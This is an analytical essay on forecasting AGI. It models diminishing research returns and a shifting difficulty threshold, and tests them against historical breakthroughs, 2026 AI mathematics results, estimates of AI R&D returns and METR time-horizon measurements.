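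The actual difficulty of building AGI is more likely to fall than rise, because researchers rarely forget a better method once they find it. It could still rise if something they depend on, such as advanced chips, became scarcer. If the threshold rises steadily, a more likely explanation is that people keep raising the standard for what counts as AGI.

A moving threshold makes measurements of β less useful for forecasting. A β of 3 with an m of 1/3 gives a 21% chance per doubling, and so does a β of 1.5 with a fixed threshold. Research productivity falls much more steeply with a β of 6 than with a β of 3, but a β of 6 with an m of 1/6 gives the same 11% chance as a β of 3 with a fixed threshold. The records Bloom and colleagues used to estimate β contain no more information about m than about k.

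The chance of AGI per doubling stays constant only if each doubling changes the threshold by the same percentage. A falling threshold probably has a lower limit, since even the best possible design needs some minimum level of technology. Suppose m is 1/3 for ten doublings, which lowers the threshold by 90%, and the threshold then stays fixed. The chance of AGI would be 21% in each of the first ten doublings and 11% in each later one.

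Sudden discoveries would also make the chance uneven. If one insight halved the threshold overnight, there would be a 29% chance that existing technology was good enough for AGI, the same chance that three ordinary doublings of research would give. If such an insight came once every three doublings, the threshold would fall as fast on average as with an m of 1/3. But the chance of AGI would be 37% in a doubling that included the insight and 11% in the others, instead of 21% in every doubling.

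Forecasters also have to allow for not knowing m. Suppose someone thinks m is equally likely to be 1/3 or −1/6. The chance of a breakthrough in the first doubling is then the average of 21% and 6%, or about 13%. Ten failed doublings in a row would be much more likely with a rising threshold (m = −1/6), so after seeing them this person should put 85% on that value and about 8% on a breakthrough in the next doubling.

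### Advances from outside the field

Much of what makes AGI easier to build may come from people who don't work on AI. In the figures Davidson used, the price of a calculation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, or halved about every 21 months. Chip companies did much of the research behind this, and a count of AI researchers doesn't include the people who did it.

The doubling rule fails with outside progress of this kind, because that progress continues whether or not AI researchers do anything. Suppose it halves the threshold every ten years (an invented rate), with β and k as before. If all AI research stopped, AI technology would stay at its current level while the threshold kept falling towards it, and the chance of AGI would be 3.4% a year, or 29% over a decade. Someone would still have to run existing methods on the better equipment, but that might take little new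 research.

When research does continue, the chance in each doubling depends on how long the doubling takes. The next table uses the earlier example of a field that has put in 100,000 researcher-years. If the threshold were fixed, every row would show 11%.

| Growth of the field | Years the doubling takes | Chance of AGI during the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort grows 11% a year | 6.6 | 29% |
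| Total effort grows 4.3% a year | 16 | 50% |
| Fixed staff of 10,000, first doubling | 10 | 37% |
| Fixed staff of 10,000, second doubling | 20 | 55% |
| Fixed staff of 10,000, third doubling | 40 | 78% |

If total effort grows at a constant rate, every doubling takes the same time and the chance of success per doubling stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from the history of a steadily growing field whether its own research or outside progress was bringing the goal closer. The two explanations lead to different forecasts once growth changes. In Davidson's forecast, thousands of years of research add little to the chance of success once the number of researchers stops growing. Those years would add a great deal if outside progress kept lowering the threshold, though that progress might also slow down if the world's whole research workforce stopped growing.

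Computer chess is a good example of outside progress because its goal hardly changed. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second. Its basic method was to search ahead through possible moves and score the resulting positions, which Claude Shannon had described in 1950.

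Deep Blue's designers improved on that method and built special chips for chess, which nobody could have made in the 1950s at any price. At the average rate in Davidson's figures, calculations became several million times cheaper in the forty years between the prediction and the match. The actual cost of reaching the goal fell mostly because of work outside computer chess, so counting only the work of chess programmers would miss much of the reason the goal came within reach. But researchers' estimate of the time needed rose from ten years to several decades.

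A forecaster can fix the doubling rule by counting the outside resource as an input. Davidson did this separately for computing power, and suggested that later researchers could define an attempt as a 1% increase in a combination of labour and computing. They would then need to decide how much computing is equivalent to a given amount of labour.

Davidson based one on ImageNet, a standard test in which AI systems identify what is in a photograph. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same ImageNet result 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. If AI research effort grew 11% a year, it doubled about once in that time, so one doubling of research was worth about five and a half doublings of computing power. He used five as his central figure.

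At that rate, falling computing prices between 1956 and 2020 were worth about seven doublings of research to a group that never increased its spending. Research effort growing at 11% a year would have doubled nine or ten times over the same period, so a forecast based on researcher-years alone could leave out a large part of the progress. Each doubling of the *combined* input might still have a constant chance of producing AGI, but the chance per doubling of research would then depend on how much computing grew over the same period.

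### Does a falling threshold count progress twice?

Defenders of a fixed threshold can reply that the technology level, A, already includes better understanding. A better research method raises A, so a forecaster who also lowers the threshold, T, counts the same discovery twice.

This reply is right about discoveries that make research itself easier, because β is a net figure. In a field with a β of 3, new ideas get harder to find even after counting the help researchers get from better instruments and software. An estimate of β based on the field's history already includes the effect of better research tools, so lowering the threshold because of them would count that effect twice.

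How to count discoveries that reduce what the finished system needs depends on how the forecaster measures A. The ImageNet result, for example, could count as either a rise in A or a fall in T. If A is the computing power in the largest AI system, better algorithms lower T, because the same result now takes less computing, and don't change A. If A is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, they raise A and don't change T.

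Suppose the largest system's computing power grows tenfold while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for AGI by a factor of 44. The next table gives the chance of reaching AGI during this period, using an invented k of 0.05 on the scale of computing power.

| How the forecaster counts | Gain on the threshold | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, fixed threshold | 10-fold | 11% |
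| Computing power, threshold falls 44-fold | 440-fold | 26% |
| Computing power adjusted for algorithms, fixed threshold | 440-fold | 26% |
| Adjusted computing power, threshold also falls 44-fold | 19,360-fold | 39% |

The two middle rows describe the same events and give the same answer. The first row leaves out the better algorithms, and the last row counts them twice.

Defenders can therefore always keep the threshold fixed by choosing a broad enough index. Davidson's A, the general level of AI technology, has no units, so one could define it to rise whenever anything brings AGI closer. T could then move only if someone changed the definition of AGI. But a forecaster who does this gives up much of the evidence about diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues measured β for transistor counts and crop yields, but nobody has measured it for an index of everything that helps to produce AGI,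 so the forecaster has to guess it. A forecaster who uses a narrow index may be able to estimate β but has to guess how the threshold moves.

The reply also fails for advances from outside the field, such as cheaper computing. In the formula A = R^(1/β), technology (A) improves only when the field's own researchers do more work, so A doesn't include gains from cheaper computing. A forecaster who lowers the threshold to allow for those gains counts them once, and would count them twice only if they had already added computing as a separate input.

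To measure A and T separately, researchers need a quantity they can record without reference to the goal, and they need to know how much of it the goal required on at least two dates. ImageNet meets both conditions because researchers could compare the computing power needed to reach the same test result at the beginning and end of the seven years, but nobody can make this comparison for AGI before it exists.

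The forecast depends on how fast the requirement falls before anyone succeeds. The 44-fold fall happened after a system had first achieved the result, so a forecaster who uses that rate could greatly overestimate the earlier decline. First successes are often inefficient, which leaves plenty of room for quick improvements afterwards. The earlier decline could also be faster, since Davidson thought the ImageNet comparison might understate the value of research by leaving out other contributions, such as the discovery of new kinds of AI system.

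## How have past breakthroughs arrived as effort grew?

The same productivity data can fit a rising, level or falling chance of a breakthrough, so it helps to look at when past breakthroughs happened. A direct test would start from a list of goals named before anyone knew which would succeed. For each goal, it would need the date people reached it or gave up, and an estimate of the work done by then.

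If each doubling of effort has the same chance of success, people will reach slightly fewer goals in each doubling than in the one before, because fewer are left. If each researcher-year has the same chance, the number of goals reached per doubling will rise at first, because later doublings contain more work. An equal chance per calendar year gives the first pattern when total effort grows at a steady percentage rate, and the second when the number of researchers stays fixed. To tell the three rules apart, we would need goals whose workforces grew at different rates.

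The main historical collections have dates but no record of the effort spent on each goal.

### Mathematical conjectures

Mathematicians often publish a conjecture, a statement they suspect is true but cannot prove, decades before anyone settles it, so the goal and its starting date are on record. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study of these dates by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. It updated the list in 2020.

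AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to account for conjectures that were still open, which an average of the times to resolution would leave out. The method is standard in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the trial ends. In a sample of ten conjectures, for example, resolving one after 20 years leaves 90% open. If four of the other nine are only 30 years old, they drop out of the calculation at that age. If one of the remaining five is resolved after 40 years, the estimated share still open is 90% × 80%, or 72%.

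The resulting curve closely matched a constant rate of resolution with a half-life of 117 years. That is about 0.6% a year, or 1 in 170, which Davidson used as one of his comparisons for AGI.

The number of mathematicians grew enormously over the period, so a constant yearly rate seems to count against the idea that every researcher-year has the same chance of success. The next table shows the share of conjectures that would still be open under each rule if half are open after 117 years. "Growing effort" means that the number of people working on each conjecture rises by 4.3% a year, Davidson's figure for a typical field. Doublings start from the end of the first year's work.

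| Years since proposal | Equal chance per year | Per doubling, growing effort | Per researcher-year, growing effort | Per doubling, steady effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 81% | Almost 100% | 72% |
| 50 | 74% | 64% | 96% | 57% |
| 117 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 41% | 44% | 6% | 48% |
| 234 | 25% | 33% | Almost 0% | 45% |

If every researcher-year had an equal chance of resolving a conjecture, then as effort grew, about four in five conjectures would be resolved between 80 and 150 years after they were proposed. The curve AI Impacts found has no such bunching. The doubling rule fits much better, staying within about ten percentage points of the yearly rule from the fiftieth year on.

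But a growing profession also produces more conjectures, so it does not necessarily put more people on each one. If the attention each conjecture received stayed level, a constant chance per year is also a constant chance per researcher-year, and the doubling rule gives the figures in the last column. In that column, a conjecture that has been open for 117 years has less than a one in ten chance of being resolved in the next 117. So the same data favour the doubling rule or count against it, depending on how much attention each conjecture received over time, which nobody recorded.

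The yearly rule and the doubling rule differ most for the first decade, when they imply that 6% and 19% of conjectures are solved, respectively. A list from Wikipedia is also weakest for that decade. A conjecture proved within a few years seldom becomes famous as a conjecture, so the list is likely to miss quick successes.

Bergal lists several other biases. Old conjectures may be easier to remember if someone solved them, which makes success look too common. Especially hard conjectures may become more notable, which has the opposite effect. The last hundred years of the curve also depend on few data points.

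The curve also pools easy and hard conjectures. The chance of solving each one might rise as work accumulates, but the easiest are solved first, leaving the harder ones. These effects could cancel out, so the rate for the group could stay steady even if the chance of solving every conjecture in it were rising.

Even a forecaster who accepts the doubling rule cannot get the chance per doubling from this study, because that chance depends on how fast total effort grows. With a half-life of 117 years, it is 9% if the total effort on an old conjecture grows by 4.3% a year, 19% if it grows by 2%, and 34% if it grows by 1%.

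### Sudden jumps in technology

Progress in chips and crops looks smooth overall. AI Impacts looked for technologies that had advanced in jumps, to judge whether AI might do the same. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The researchers began with around ninety suggestions of possible jumps (AI Impacts, 2019), many from replies to questions they had posted on Facebook and Quora.

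The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two a year, and five years later someone reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, so it came 95 years early. They counted any jump of at least ten years, called those of at least a hundred years "large", and judged by eye which ones clearly broke from a well-established trend.

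Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress, and 15 had a large jump. In 12 trends, a large jump was also a clear break from the earlier trend, and ten events produced all of these jumps. The first nuclear weapons delivered roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. A superconductor discovered in 1987 delivered 140 years of progress in the record temperature for superconductivity, which then began to climb by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

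Some famous breakthroughs did not show up as jumps. Penicillin did not cut US deaths from syphilis abruptly enough to count as one. AlexNet, the 2012 system that convinced many researchers of the promise of neural networks, reduced errors in the ImageNet image recognition competition in line with progress over the previous two years. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs never made ten years' worth of progress at once.

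The choice of metric made a large difference. Jumps appeared in 13 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of six that came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. A builder with enough money can make a tower much taller than the last one, so the Eiffel Tower's jump of roughly 10,000 years reflects a decision to spend heavily at least as much as a discovery.

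The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship size was growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early if growth was already faster than exponential.

AI Impacts picked trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is a loose upper limit on how common large, clear jumps are. These jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend on average, and occurred about once per thousand years of data.

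If the difficulty threshold (T) lies inside a jump, a forecaster who extrapolates the earlier curve can be wrong by a century or more, even if they know exactly where the threshold is. Nobody could have predicted the date of the atomic bomb from the rate at which chemists were improving explosives. But the study measures jumps in years and doesn't count the researchers behind them, so we can't tell from it whether breakthroughs became more or less frequent with each doubling of effort.

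### Nobel Prize-winning discoveries

Clancy's *Science is getting harder* describes a 2018 attempt by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen to measure the breakthroughs themselves. They showed physicists, chemists and life scientists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might have to choose between giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won in 1927. Collison and Nielsen then estimated how likely a discovery from each decade was to be judged more important than one from another decade.

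*Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), extracted on Slashdot, reports that the 1970s and 1980s did not do well in physics. It leaves out later decades because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, too few to compare.

If every researcher-year had an equal chance of producing an important discovery, the ratings should have risen. If the number of physicists grew by 4.3% a year, the 1980s had about twelve times as many researcher-years as the 1920s and should have produced about twelve times as many discoveries of any given importance, giving the prize committee much stronger candidates. An equal chance per doubling predicts that a steadily growing field will make about the same number of important discoveries each decade, much like the flat yearly count of new drugs, so the ratings should stay roughly level. A real decline in the ratings would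 mean that important discoveries were getting rarer even per doubling.

Prizes are a poor way to decide between these. The committee awards one physics prize in most years however many great discoveries physicists have made, so the number of prizes doesn't measure the rate of discovery. UnHerd suggested that committees may also now wait longer to see which discoveries prove significant, and Clancy's figures are consistent with that. Before the 1970s, about 90% of awards went to work published in the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the share was closer to 50%. A long wait would explain why work from the 1990s had won so few prizes by 2018, even if much of it was excellent.

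The survey has its own bias towards older discoveries. Physicists learned about the Compton effect as students and have had ninety years to build on it, while a discovery from the 1980s has had less time to become a foundation for other work. An important discovery also isn't necessarily a difficult one. It can matter enormously because it came first and opened up a field, even if it took little time or equipment.

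### The mathematics results of 2026

An October 2026 project in mathematics came closer to a direct test, although an AI did the work. OpenAI gave an unreleased AI model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI then posted solutions or progress on 372 of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

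*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Four days after the release, 42% had complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

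The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of the list. At the rate AI Impacts found for famous conjectures, mathematicians would have needed about ten years to settle the same share. The comparison is rough because most of the 4,000 problems are less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia.

All of these problems were open when OpenAI chose them, but some took the model a few hours and others were beyond it. A problem's fame was a poor guide to how hard the model would find it. Leech and colleagues found that the model had solved 90 (18%) of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics, while it had made any progress on 9% of the full list. OpenAI may have worked harder on the famous problems. It did not use its standard procedure for one of the most striking results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where nobody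 had been able to rule them out.

These totals don't show whether difficulty is spread evenly over doublings of effort, as Cotton-Barratt assumed. Testing that would require counts of solutions at several levels of effort. If the 234 solutions came evenly over ten doublings of computing time, solving half the list would take about 75 more doublings. If most came in the last doubling, a few more might be enough to reach half. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the rate may depend heavily on the choice of problems and the method.

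A benchmark from the research group Epoch AI comes closer to the ideal test. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a fixed list of open problems. The group runs each new AI system on the list four times, with a limit of one million tokens (the units of text that a model produces) per run, and records which problems are solved. Repeating the runs with limits of two million and then four million tokens would directly measure the chance of a solution per doubling, at least for one system.

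### Why decades of effort did not predict the date

Suppose mathematicians had already put 100 researcher-years into each of the 4,000 problems, and count each attempt by the model as one more researcher-year, which is generous for a few hours of computing. If each doubling of effort on a problem has a 10% chance of solving it, we would expect about six solutions. To expect 234, we would have to count each attempt as 49 researcher-years.

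One explanation is that many of the problems had received far less work than their age suggests. A problem can stay open for fifty years because only one person tried it, for a month. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), said AI models are good at searching long lists for easy problems, which is tedious work that people don't want. Some of the problems on such lists had already been solved. Much of the early AI help with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős was a kind of literature search, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*.

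Neglect cannot explain all of AI's successes on unsolved math problems. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, said that GPT 5.6 Pro had twice solved a problem on its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes him as finding this "very strange and not particularly pleasant".

In those cases, the difficulty depended on who was trying. A person needs years to learn one area of mathematics, and few people know the methods of three or four. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked with Tao on an earlier AI project, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have needed a few months to get any one of their results. His team got comparable results in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. If the missing step was a known method from a distant field, another decade of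 work by the same specialists might have barely raised the chance of success, while a new kind of researcher could find the method quickly.

Solving some problems also made others easier. The model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have fractional solutions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the one on the zeta function. An estimate of the difficulty of Hilbert's problem based on past attempts would not have accounted for these new results. When new results lower the threshold for solving a problem, the chance of a breakthrough per doubling of effort becomes uneven.

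The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on the centre line of a strip. The October paper showed that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a narrowing sliver. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called this a strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the full hypothesis on November 20.

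Measured by the width of the excluded region, there was almost no progress for 167 years, then a first large gain, and six weeks later the region was complete. Under AI Impacts' half-life, a conjecture has a 37% chance of staying open for 167 years, so the wait was not unusual. The same half-life implies that a conjecture still open at the start of 2026 had about a 0.6% chance of being resolved that year, the same as in 1926.

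Nobody could have used the record of human work on these problems to predict when AI models would become useful to mathematicians, because that depended on AI research. This holds even if, as a defender of the doubling rule could argue, only work with the new method counts, so three hours can contain many doublings.

### Goals missing from the record

Every collection described above records successes better than failures. Nobel Prizes, for example, cover only successful research. Tao cautioned that the successes of AI models were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures", and OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempts is valuable because it shows how many attempts produced the successes. The median of 75 years for Davidson's eleven successful technologies also excludes projects that never succeeded.

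Abandoned goals are the hardest to find in the historical record. Suppose people set 300 goals. They reach 20 within months, which nobody records, and 80 more after many years. They abandon and forget another 120, and the last 80 stay on record as open. A historian would find 160 goals and calculate a success rate of 50%, but the true rate is 33%. The record can also understate the success rate. If people had reached 200 goals quickly and abandoned only 20, the historian would find the same 160 goals, but the true rate would be 74%.

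A list of abandoned goals would still need the date when work stopped. If researchers drop a project after three doublings of effort and a century passes, there are three failures under the doubling rule, but a hundred or more under a rule based on calendar years if nobody notices that the work ended. People also abandon some goals because they no longer want the result. For example, nobody tries to breed faster horses for mail carriages any more, and there is no record of whether breeders were close to succeeding.

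Conjectures also have an advantage over things people want to build, because mathematicians can settle a conjecture by proving or disproving it. In OpenAI's release, 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. A disproved conjecture counts as a success in AI Impacts' data, but someone trying to build a machine that turns out to be impossible can't succeed, unless a proof of impossibility counts as reaching the goal. The rate at which conjectures are resolved is therefore likely to be too high an estimate for goals that people can reach only by making something work.

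## Does AI research fit the pattern, and is AGI a single threshold?

Davidson assumed, without testing it, that AI research has diminishing returns like those in chips and crops. Other researchers have since tried to measure the returns. Most of them track software efficiency, which rises when better methods get the same result from less computing power. If a new image recognition program needs a tenth of the computing power that an equally accurate one needed five years earlier, software efficiency has risen tenfold.

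### Estimates of the returns to AI research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the same growth model as Bloom and colleagues and fits it to several kinds of software. It reports r, the percentage by which efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%. As long as effort grows at a steady rate, the diminishing-returns exponent (β) is 1/r, so an r of 2 gives a β of 0.5. The ranges in the table cover 90% of the probability, and the range for chess is calculated from its standard error.

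| Software | Period | r | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 0.7 (0.4–1.2) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 0.6 (0.3–2.2) |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 0.3 (0.1–0.8) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 0.9 (0.3–4.1) |
| Stockfish chess program | 2013–2024 | 0.8 (0.6–1.1) | 1.2 (0.9–1.7) |

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and a more efficient system needs less practice. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, within fixed limits.

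The first four rows rest on very little data. For each one, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for progress, such as efficiency in computer vision doubling every nine months. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. Before using the data, they allowed r to be almost anything, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, and one figure was enough to narrow it to the ranges in the table. They also assumed that β was above zero, so these four rows are no evidence that returns diminish.

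The chess data are better. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Their fit puts β clearly above zero, but its size is less certain. Dividing the yearly growth in efficiency (55%) by the yearly growth in testing (23%) gives an r of 2.4, about three times the estimate from the full model. The number of tests also measures computing as much as human work.

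They found a deeper problem when they reanalysed the figures for the whole US economy. Research effort and total factor productivity (TFP) rose together so steadily that 67 years of data provided only about three years' worth of information for separating the effects in the model. They could not rule out that research effort had no influence on TFP. AI has the same problem, because the number of researchers, their spending and the efficiency of their software have all grown together.

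People who use these estimates often want to know whether β is above or below 1, because that affects what happens if AI takes over the research. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. In the growth model, this doubles the growth rate, while the greater difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^β. Ideas get harder to find whether β is 0.7 or 1.2, but each doubling of efficiency speeds up growth by 23% in the first case and slows it by 13% in the second.

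Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and make AI progress much faster. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates put a lot of probability on β being below 1, but their ranges also include values above 1, and they rely on poor measures of effort and progress.

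AI research probably has diminishing returns, with a β of around 1 when progress is measured by software efficiency. As with chips and corn, the value of β depends on how progress is measured, and it isn't enough by itself to estimate the chance of AGI.

### Separating researchers from computing power

Growth in computing power makes these estimates harder to interpret. Researchers seldom observe algorithmic progress directly, so they take the growth in what AI systems can do, subtract the part explained by extra computing power, and credit the rest to better algorithms, much as economists calculate TFP.

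*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model in which this method fails. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithm quality times computing power. In the model, good algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them, so capability equals computing power times *the smaller of* algorithm quality and computing power. If algorithm quality stays at 1,000 while computing power rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. The usual method attributes a factor of 10 to computing power and the other factor of 10 to better algorithms, even though algorithm quality did not change.

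Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this describes much of the progress in language models. Earlier work implied that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the missing progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the previous design grows with computing power, so developers of the largest models saw gains of tens of thousands of times, while developers of small models saw far smaller gains.

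*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had treated gains that grow with scale as negligible, because including them barely changed how well the model fitted past results. The two studies disagree about what caused the same improvements, which suggests that the historical record alone can't settle much.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the progress usually credited to researchers happened only because companies bought more computers. An estimate of β that attributes all of that progress to research is then too low, and doubling research without a matching increase in computing power would bring less progress than the estimate implies. Researchers might also overlook some good methods, because a method that works best at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment.

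It is hard to say how much progress would slow, though. Researchers may have developed methods that need enormous computing power *because* they expected to have it. If computing power had stopped growing in 2015, they might have found more methods that work well in small systems.

### When AI does some of the research

A count of researcher-years also has to account for AI systems that do research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns that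 would stop the pace from increasing further.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson considered what the assessment means for returns to research. Progress had sped up, so either AI systems had added more research labour than he expected, or each unit of research was producing more progress, which would mean a lower β. He mostly favoured the first explanation. Growth in computing power had not sped up in the same way, so he thought the faster progress ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power limits research. A shortage could still slow research later.

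Under the doubling rule, AI labour brings AGI closer even if the chance per doubling never changes. When total effort grows by 11% a year, it doubles about one and a half times in ten years. If AI labour made the total double every year, it would double ten times in that period. If each doubling had a 4% chance of producing AGI, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of AGI within the decade would rise from 6% to 34%. A proper forecast would require estimating how many human researcher-years a given amount of AI work is worth, which probably differs between writing code and choosing what to study.

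### Can smooth improvement produce sudden abilities?

An ability that people care about might appear abruptly even if research effort and software efficiency grow smoothly. Jason Wei and colleagues made this claim in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On three-digit addition, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply.

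Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the way people scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right. If mistakes in different digits are independent, steady improvement on single digits looks like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
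|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps in arithmetic scores became smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities people had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

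Their reply explains where the jumps came from, but some jumps of this kind matter in practice. A hundred-step research project may fail if a single step goes wrong. Raising a system's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise the share of such projects it finishes from 37% to 90%. If AGI means completing long projects without help, it could arrive quickly while every underlying skill improves gradually. Forecasters could see it coming if they measured the error rate on single steps instead of counting only finished projects.

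### Task length and reliability

METR's best-known measurement rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, usually in software. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and a system's 50% time horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best systems had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

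By May 2026 the best systems were too capable for METR's existing tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated assessment for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

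The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable, at least on earlier versions of the data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for people's failed attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of about four months, an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches a given task length by only about five months.

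Steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete does not imply steady growth in their difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains. This counts against the assumption that equal percentage gains in technology have equal chances of producing AGI, because equal percentage gains in task length were not equally difficult even in the recent past.

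A system's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, but it can consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks near that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The consistent failures suggest that it lacks some skills, as well as making careless errors.

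The missing skills differ by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both horizons doubled every four months, the visual one would lag by about two years. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its employees judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, but they cannot easily do this for a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

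Performance at work is lower too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures and 41 times longer than Google's for the same models. Some of the gap may come from staff giving AI tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. He also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

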